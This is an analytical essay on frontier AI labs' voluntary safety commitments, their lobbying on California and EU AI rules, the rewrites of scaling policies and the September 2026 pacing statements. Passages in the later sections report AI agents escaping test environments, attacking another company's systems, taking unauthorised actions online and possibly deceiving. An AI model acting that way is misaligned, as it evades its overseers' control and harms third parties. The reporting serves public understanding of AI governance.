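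In May 2023, the same month he called for licensing before the US Senate, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. He could consistently want strict rules for future models and light ones for GPT-3, but a licensing law that does not exist is also easier to support than a detailed law that is about to pass. The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the wording OpenAI had opposed. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it is unclear how much OpenAI contributed to the omission.

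### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly turned some of the voluntary promises into law. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols against catastrophic harms, and the state's attorney general would have helped enforce them. Wiener said the bill asked the labs "to do what they've already committed to doing", according to TechYes' *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*.

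OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter dated 21 August. It argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It listed the White House commitments among the federal efforts already under way, and said they had "reinforced our existing practices". OpenAI was thus citing voluntary commitments as a reason not to pass a law. The quoted remark also suggests that the commitments had changed little at OpenAI.

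OpenAI wanted federal regulation instead and named three bills in Congress that it supported. OpenAI said the bills would back the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and pay for AI education, but none of these measures would require a lab to test a model.

Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)). This was a little unfair, because OpenAI did object to state agencies overseeing the risks of biological and nuclear weapons. But it never argued that the safety protocols were unreasonable. If OpenAI meant to do what the bill required anyway, the law's cost to the company (R in the inequality) came mostly from enforcement, lawsuits and the risk of conflicting rules in other states. Its opposition suggests it considered this cost substantial.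 The forestalling explanation also requires that OpenAI made its earlier promises in the hope of preventing such laws. The letter, written 13 months after the White House commitments, is weak evidence of that.

Google and Meta also raised concerns in letters to Wiener, ThePrint reported. Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development. Anthropic at first declined to support the bill, but called its core aims worthy and proposed substantial changes, many of which legislators adopted. On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

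Anthropic's position can be read two ways. It helped weaken a safety bill, but it was also the only one of these four companies to conclude that the bill was probably worth having. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar scaling policies but reached different conclusions about the bill, so having such a policy is weak evidence of whether a lab wants to avoid regulation.

### Did the labs want binding rules?

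Defenders of the labs can point out that OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all asked for some kind of regulation. The White House commitments also fit this defence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. It would be odd to write that into a document meant to prevent such regulations, though officials may have insisted on it.

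A company risks very little by supporting regulation in general terms. Anthropic's lukewarm backing for SB 1047 is stronger evidence because the bill was close to passing and would have applied to Anthropic itself. But the company had spent weeks trying to change the bill and had partly shaped the version it backed.

The dates are evidence against the idea that companies wrote their safety frameworks to stop SB 1047, which legislators were debating in the summer of 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before Wiener introduced the bill, and six of the Seoul signatories waited until February 2025, more than four months after the veto. The EU's rules were still taking shape at both times, so the companies could have been trying to forestall or soften those.

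### How well did companies keep the White House commitments?

Wang and colleagues checked whether the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had kept them. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had outsiders attack its models and whether it had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if it had published evidence by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

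The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that joined that September averaged 45%.

Protection of model weights was the weakest area. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which the researchers scored at 0% in one place and 100% in another. No other company got full marks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points.

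This pattern fits the reputation explanation. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising, and few showed that they were guarding the weights, which customers never see. But the researchers counted only what companies had published, so any undisclosed practice scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish their practices. A company might also keep its security measures secret to avoid helping thieves.

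The low score on rewards for reporting flaws, which averaged 34% with eight companies at zero, is harder to excuse. A reward programme works only if outsiders know about it, so the lack of any public sign of one is good evidence that a company had no programme covering its AI systems. Keeping this promise also cost little compared with securing model weights. The failure suggests that many signatories gave the commitments little attention after the announcement, as one would expect if they had signed mainly to be named as signatories.

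Some low scores have more innocent explanations. Several of the companies that joined in September 2023 mostly don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them. The White House had at least closed the July loophole for companies behind the frontier by making the September version cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own previous best.

High scores aren't evidence of a particular motive either. A lab that believed in the commitments would publish evidence of keeping them, but so would one that wanted to impress customers or persuade lawmakers that no law was necessary. OpenAI, which had the best score, opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic, only three points behind, cautiously supported it. The study also has no scores from before July 2023 or for companies that never signed, so it can't show how much of this behaviour the commitments caused.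 Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they had done to meet a pledge within six months of making it, partly to show which changes the pledge had caused.

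## What happened to the commitments when the pressure changed?

The US government turned against AI safety rules in January 2025, and no lab is known to have withdrawn its scaling policy in response. But by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. The policies could evidently survive without federal pressure, and the labs probably weakened them mainly for fear of falling behind competitors.

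### What a change in pressure can show

If pressure sustains a commitment, the commitment should weaken when the pressure ends. A new law should change the behavior of reluctant companies most, because willing ones already do much of what it requires.

The loss of federal pressure is an imperfect test of why labs adopted their commitments, because other things changed at the same time. It reduced the benefits of keeping a safety measure, but the measures were also becoming more demanding, because more capable models need stronger safeguards. Either change could explain a weaker policy in 2026. The pressures also overlapped. The Paris deadline for the Seoul pledges came three weeks after President Trump took office, when the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was already in draft.

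### After January 2025

When Trump revoked Biden's executive order, he ended its requirement to report safety tests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what followed. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and for limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws. Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. In December another executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The administration also renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

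The table shows what the main developers did between the revocation and the end of February 2026.

| Company | Kept, added or strengthened | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | The promise to pause |
| OpenAI | More detailed reports on its safeguards | Persuasion as a tracked risk; fixed safeguards whatever competitors do |
| Google DeepMind | Two revisions of its framework | Google's separate pledge not to build weapons |
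| xAI | A full policy in place of its draft | – |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | Their first frameworks | – |

In December 2025 METR still listed all five companies that had policies when Trump took office: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver. At least six of the other seven on the list published theirs within weeks of the revocation. If the policies had depended on pressure from Washington, some of the five companies would probably have dropped theirs, and fewer others would have published new ones. But the companies had also made their promise to Britain and South Korea, so they still had some outside reason to keep it.

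OpenAI loosened its policy less than three months after the revocation, but the reasons it gave were not political. Under the April 2025 revision, it tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It decided that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and it moved nuclear weapons and autonomous replication to a list of subjects for further research. Fortune (2025) reported that EU regulators had also loosened their draft code, making testing for disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory.

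The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors did.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to weaken its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced the change, and a section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* headed "Marginal risk" sets out the conditions. OpenAI would have to:

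- confirm rigorously that the other developer had done this
- judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim

The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a competitor releases an equally capable model that blocks 40%. Many of the people OpenAI turns away could use the other model. OpenAI could then lower its own figure to 41% and still be more protective than the competitor, provided it judged that the overall risk had barely changed. If every other lab had the same clause, they could all end up just above 40%, a level effectively set by the least careful company.

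The second condition should prevent some of this. Not everyone who wants to misuse a model will know which one has the weakest safeguards, so two poorly protected models are probably worse than one. But OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the clause's critics, according to Fortune.

The change of administration can't explain why labs began to make their safeguards depend on competitors. The date of the clause fits the theory that labs relaxed once Washington stopped pressing them, but Anthropic had adopted a similar clause in October 2024, before the presidential election. Anthropic's first policy allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency. As GovAI points out, the second version let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent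 protections. Anthropic would then make the case to the US government for regulation. METR had suggested an exception of this kind in 2023, when scaling policies were new.

### Anthropic's rewrite

Under the second version of its policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less. Under the third, from February 2026, it begins with less demanding safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also used to require itself, at higher capability levels, to have security good enough to stop a state from stealing the weights, but it now recommends this to the whole industry instead.

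Anthropic's rules on automated research changed in a similar way. Anthropic had promised that once a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers, the company would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy sets a single, higher threshold, which a model reaches when it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong safety argument at that point but does not commit itself to making one.

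Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective protections if it could do so at a similar cost.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

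Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave more specific reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would, within two years, reach capability levels that people understood the old policy to say required protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He thought that some competitors close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that the pause might look like a false alarm, because tests could show that a model was not clearly safe long before they could persuade anyone that it was dangerous.

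Anthropic and Karnofsky differ on how much politics mattered. Anthropic blamed an anti-regulatory climate in its announcement. Karnofsky wrote that he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely, and that the main reason for the change was the old policy's design flaws. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a month after Trump took office, but he had also just joined the company full-time. The political climate looks more like a background condition than a trigger. A government willing to make every lab pause would have removed the competitive problem, but Anthropic had been preparing to operate without one since at least October 2024.

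### Did the old policy change what Anthropic did?

Karnofsky's best example is protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusal to give dangerous help. He believes Anthropic would not have protected its models so well against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized the filters this needed largely because the policy required them. Other teams then had to build them into Anthropic's products, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and make sure that partners selling Claude used them too. Many people on these teams had other priorities, and a public goal backed by the company's leaders made it harder for them to put the work off.

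The effect on security was more mixed. The policy prompted a concerted effort to protect the weights, including limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so that very large files would take a long time to steal. But staff disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled employees with permission to use the weights. Karnofsky also worried that the company had neglected less glamorous security work. The next level of safeguards created little urgency because the goals were too abstract and too far out of reach.

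He had an obvious interest in showing that the policy worked and that it needed changing, but his account deserves some weight because it is detailed and partly unflattering. He is unsure whether the jailbreak work was worth the effort, and he describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

If he is right, the policy worked much as he had hoped in 2023, by making failure embarrassing. He thinks the new policy's published safety goals can still do this without the threat of a pause. Anthropic has revised the policy more often since the rewrite, four times between April and July 2026 compared with three times in its first two years.

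### The dispute over the promise to pause

Critics deny that the promise was ever as conditional as Karnofsky suggests. One commenter on his post quoted an earlier explanation of such policies, which said companies would delay development "if needed" to get safeguards in place. The commenter thought it would be odd if this included the unstated condition "unless other groups are not also delaying", but accepted that the explanation had relied largely on government action and had discussed escape clauses.

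Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the industry-wide retreat a "moving goalpost". GovAI's analysts first reacted badly to Anthropic's change but became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and publish more about the risks. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Even so, they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because the old promise had made such a release more embarrassing.

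Karnofsky had considered waiting until Anthropic needed the escape clause. He feared that if Anthropic used it, other companies would learn that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. A critic could answer that they learned the same thing earlier from the rewrite.

Anthropic's conduct partly supports the claim that it abandoned its commitments once they became burdensome. It dropped the next level of safeguards before its models had reached the point that required them. But the level 3 safeguards were burdensome too, and Anthropic built and kept them. It could continue to compete with the level 3 safeguards in place, whereas the higher levels might have forced it to stop.

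OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company faced a similar choice in 2026 with Astra. This was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical", in this case for cyberattacks, so it needed stronger safeguards even during development. Constantin reported that the new monitoring alone added a computing overhead of about 20%. That is a large overhead, but OpenAI could absorb it and still compete with other labs. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached this level, yet its September 2026 announcement still linked to the April 2025 version.

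If competition was the obstacle, Anthropic should have wanted rules that bind everyone. GovAI made this point in March 2026 and found the company's efforts inadequate. Three months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for a system like the one for aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and government power to block dangerous models. He also promised substantial financial backing for Anthropic's proposals. This makes the argument about competition somewhat more credible, although a company gives up little by calling for a law that may never pass.

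### What the new laws require

The table compares the EU's code with the two US state laws, mainly following CSIS.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and others that the EU designates | Models above 10^26, with the main duties on developers earning over $500 million a year | Much the same as California |
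| Safety framework | Required | Required, and public | Required, and public |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions | Disclose whether it took place | Disclose whether it took place |
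| Manipulation of the public | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect against cyberattacks. The EU's code of practice explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still obey the Act. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the code went beyond the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which resembles a scaling policy, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

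Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists SB 53's other main duties, which include sharing assessments of catastrophic risk and protecting whistleblowers. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, although some provisions start later, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

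SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law doesn't require annual outside audits and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million.

It is not clear how many companies the California law covers. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* expected it to apply to five to eight companies, but wrote that no existing model had reached the law's 10^26 threshold. CSIS, using outside estimates from May 2026, counted three models above it, all from xAI or OpenAI.

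### What companies published before and after

OpenAI's policy on manipulation is the clearest evidence that a law changed the contents of a safety policy. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but its May 2026 compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers "harmful manipulation", including election interference. The California law does not require this, so the EU code is almost certainly the reason. The change is limited so far. OpenAI set three tiers of danger for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, but none for manipulation. It says manipulation may be better handled by monitoring a model after release.

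Anthropic wrote a document for regulators, the Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy. TensorFeed dates it to December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. If the estimates CSIS used are right, the law may not yet have applied to any of Anthropic's models. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for threats to human existence or global stability, while SB 53 sets a much lower threshold of about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

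The prediction about reluctant companies holds only partly. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the US and EU deadlines approached. Meta's first framework covered only misuse, but by June 2026 it also covered loss of control, as both state laws do. xAI changed less. The institute found no procedure linking xAI's thresholds to its model release decisions, which makes the thresholds effectively non-binding.

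Mistral AI, the company EU law seemed most likely to change, signed the whole code but still had not published a full framework in June 2026. It may have had a private one, since OpenAI describes its public document as a summary of the framework it maintains under the code. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) had not published a full framework either.

The laws seem to have had more effect on how much companies wrote than on how strictly they bound themselves. The index that credited companies with fuller frameworks also found that some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. All the companies it criticised for weakening their promises to pause had also published more.

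### Did the voluntary policies lead to the laws?

The designers of scaling policies hoped that governments would eventually require what companies had tried out. Governments have largely done so when it comes to having a written policy. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules. Karnofsky, judging his own project, wrote that much of the most promising regulation consists of requiring companies to have such a policy, but he saw no law close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

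CSIS found that state bills close to existing industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no later bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan kept that requirement. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 but then removed it. They also removed it from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Illinois kept it in a similar law, SB 315, so industry practice did not strictly limit what could become law.

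However, the voluntary policies were only one source of the rules. Very few companies had a policy when the EU enacted its AI Act in June 2024, so the policies could have shaped the Act far less than they shaped the later code. Biden's executive order supplied the 10^26 threshold that most of the state bills use. CSIS describes the company policies and the laws as evolving together, because many of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. For example, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led the EU group that wrote the code's measures for reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the EU code and the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto.

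Labs also lobbied for the laws directly. Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic did publish a model transparency law while the states were debating theirs. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in June 2026 its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed a national framework based on these three state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the proposal came a day after a White House order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI may have come to accept the state laws, or it may have wanted a mild national law before anyone wrote a stricter one.

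Without the voluntary policies, California would probably still have passed some law on catastrophic risks, since it had nearly done so in 2024. But lawmakers would have found it harder to require a document that no company had ever written. The policies made a modest law easier to pass, and perhaps gave legislators a reason not to pass a stronger one.

### Why some promises last

The White House briefly considered compulsory review of new models in spring 2026. Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to selected users that April, because the model could find thousands of software flaws on its own. An executive order in June instead made government testing before release voluntary. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. xAI had the weakest safety record of the five, so its agreement suggests that government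 pressure can change a reluctant company's behavior without a law. The companies may also have hoped that cooperating would keep the review voluntary.

Government pressure thus helps explain when companies promise something new, but its removal in 2025 did not undo what they had already promised. Once a company has assigned staff to a safeguard and built it into its products, keeping it is easier than creating it was, and the company would have to explain removing it. This would explain the survival of Anthropic's filters better than continuing pressure from researchers or officials would. The leaders' convictions may have helped too, though they did not save the promise to pause, which had no staff or equipment behind it and whose full burden was still to come.

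The law now gives companies a reason to keep publishing frameworks even if their leaders lose interest, but it may also discourage ambitious promises. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so breaking an ambitious promise in one could lead to a fine. Anthropic and OpenAI can avoid this risk by putting their more ambitious goals in a separate voluntary policy, which they are still free to rewrite.

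## Why did four labs endorse slowing down in September 2026?

New evidence of danger probably persuaded the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that development should slow. A resignation and an alarmed Congress probably led them to say so that particular week. Musk's and Hassabis's agreement is harder to explain, because neither promised to do anything. Commercial interest could have influenced all four, but their incentives were more mixed than the labs' critics suggest.

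### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Days later, employees of the leading labs published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,386 by 19 September. The signatories wrote that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone and that the world lacked the tools for slowing down together, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

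On 7 August, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of ability at cyberattacks, and that it would suspend any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 reported in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had gone further because of the July incident and Astra's abilities. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and its largest run was still on hold. But on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

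Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 7 or 8 September (reports differ). He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic, and he gave up his shares by leaving. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had done so but kept racing because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

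People leaving OpenAI had made similar complaints before, but this time senior staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

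*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action that week. On Friday 11 September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Amodei published his essay the next morning, and the other three leaders had endorsed it by evening.

### What did Amodei promise?

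Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI systems helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the July incident. It did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He asked every lab to act as if the incident had happened to it.

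He also said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Spending extra time studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The table separates Anthropic's own promise from his requests. It follows the essay and the fuller summary in Parekh (2026), *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

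| Step | What Anthropic promised | What Amodei asked of others |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside each lab | To begin at once, whatever competitors did | Governments should require other frontier labs to do the same |
| Coordination among democracies | Nothing on its own | Companies should agree on standards and limits on pace; governments should regulate every US frontier lab and relax antitrust law where necessary |
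| Global coordination | Nothing on its own | Democracies should seek agreements with authoritarian governments, and keep advanced chips out of China |

Anthropic promised to give evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, and to let them examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove material for reasons such as security or commercial confidentiality, but the evaluators could then tell the public that the missing material mattered.

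Amodei preferred to limit the pace through checkpoints based on what a model can do, because he thought companies could more easily get around limits on computing power. For example, a model able to escape common test environments would need certified evidence of good behaviour before release.

The essay did not require Anthropic to slow down. Evaluators can check whether a lab is keeping a promise about pace, but Anthropic had not made one. Altman's matching promise did not commit OpenAI to slowing down either. On 12 September, the heads of four labs agreed that development should slow, but none committed his company to doing so.

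### New evidence of danger

OpenAI's behaviour fits this explanation best. Its agents had caused the July incident, its own tests had given cause for alarm about Astra, and it restricted its work five weeks before the pacing statements. If evidence was the cause, one would expect the company closest to it to act first. Coxon's resignation and the panic in Congress came too late to explain the August pause.

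More evidence arrived before Amodei's essay. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by models during safety tests, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that new models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet and might have behaved deceptively. METR published its investigation of the July incident on 26 August, and Amodei cited it. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

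Amodei also moved toward endorsing a slowdown over the year. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In June he called for mandatory testing, in July he signed the letter asking for tools to make a slowdown possible, and in September he called for a slowdown. He may have been responding to mounting evidence, but public concern about AI was also growing over those months.

Outsiders can only partly check the labs' explanation, because the claim that AI was speeding up its own development rests largely on what the labs saw internally. Some people doubted OpenAI's reasons for the August pause. 刘 quoted commenters who wondered whether labs would start using safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, since nobody outside could tell the difference. But OpenAI had a commercial reason not to pause. Its revenue had grown by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7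 billion, which disappointed some investors, and Altman said the pause would affect later releases.

New evidence explains less about the other two labs. Neither Musk nor Hassabis mentioned an incident at his own company.

### Did employees force the issue?

Amodei and two of his Anthropic co-founders signed the July letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies officially endorsed it. So although the letter looks like pressure from employees, the leaders who signed it were not obviously giving in to that pressure.

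Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter, and on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zuckerberg was not among the leaders who endorsed slowing down in September. The support of senior signatories was apparently not enough to change his mind. Musk did endorse slowing down, although The Next Web did not list his company among those whose staff had signed.

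Coxon's resignation is a more likely explanation for the timing. Amodei published his essay four or five days later, after his own staff had told the public that their work might kill everyone and that they had no full plan to prevent it. Anthropic was unusually vulnerable to such criticism because it recruits on its reputation for safety.

Coxon is less likely to have caused the proposal itself. Someone could write a 3,800-word essay in four days, but a decision to let outsiders work inside the company and publish what they find probably took longer. OpenAI was already discussing pacing too. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay dated 6 September, has a section on pacing recursive self-improvement. A draft of Amodei's essay from before 7 September would show that the resignation affected at most its timing.

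### Congress and the midterms

Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were preparing a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu had a bipartisan bill that would require a "kill switch". Sanders had been threatening action in the Senate since August, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026), so political pressure did not begin with Coxon.

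The immediate threat of legislation was small, however. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders planned to spend some of them on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. In September 2026, a lab that feared legislation was therefore thinking at least several months ahead.

Amodei also did not act much like someone trying to forestall regulation. He asked for rules covering every US frontier lab, and he had proposed in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Parekh points out that days after that proposal, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about three weeks. Amodei still asked for regulation again. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that in November Amodei opposed a federal law that would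 broadly stop states from making stricter rules. Amodei also argued that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. A lab trying to escape strict rules would usually want both protections.

The prospect of legislation could still have affected when he spoke and what he proposed. Congress had rarely paid so much attention to AI, and a company that expects a law has good reason to publish its preferred version before lawmakers write their own.

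### Did the others follow Amodei?

OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise about evaluators, and Altman more or less said so. Two and a half hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman called the commitment "a great idea" and added that "we will do the same", in a post quoted by the blogger Manton Reece in a piece also called *Pacing the Frontier*. This is about the strongest evidence of imitation in the history of these commitments. OpenAI might already have been planning something similar, but Altman presented it as matching a competitor. The company began a pilot in November.

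Altman already had the idea of slowing down before Amodei's essay came out. He wrote in the same post that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", and the company had used the word in the title of its August announcement, 25 days before the essay. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the July letter, which probably explains why they used the same term.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how he thinks imitation works. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost without fail become much more interested in the practice. That process is too slow to explain a same-day reply, though it might help explain why OpenAI kept its word. Amodei offers only his own experience as evidence. Mowshowitz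 adds that candidates might praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

Hassabis needed less persuading. He had already proposed a body to review models before launch, and a signatory of the July letter had named him among the leaders who publicly supported being able to slow down. Amodei's essay gave him an occasion to restate roughly the view he already held.

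Musk's motive is harder to determine. Berkowitz wrote that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the open letter of March 2023 before building a frontier lab of his own. His statement that "Dario is right" could express an old conviction or a wish not to lead the one lab that argued against safety that week, and it is too short to show which.

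### Stock market plans and the charge of regulatory capture

That Saturday night, David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their support for a slowdown would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or election-season manipulation. Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules that serve them instead of the public. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead.

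Some facts supported the critics. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive, Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Amodei also wanted the government to help competitors coordinate without breaking antitrust law, and critics of large companies have good reason to be wary of that. He named METR as a possible evaluator, but Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that sceptics had listed financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. New rules could also hurt the makers of open models, which are often cheaper than those of the leading labs.

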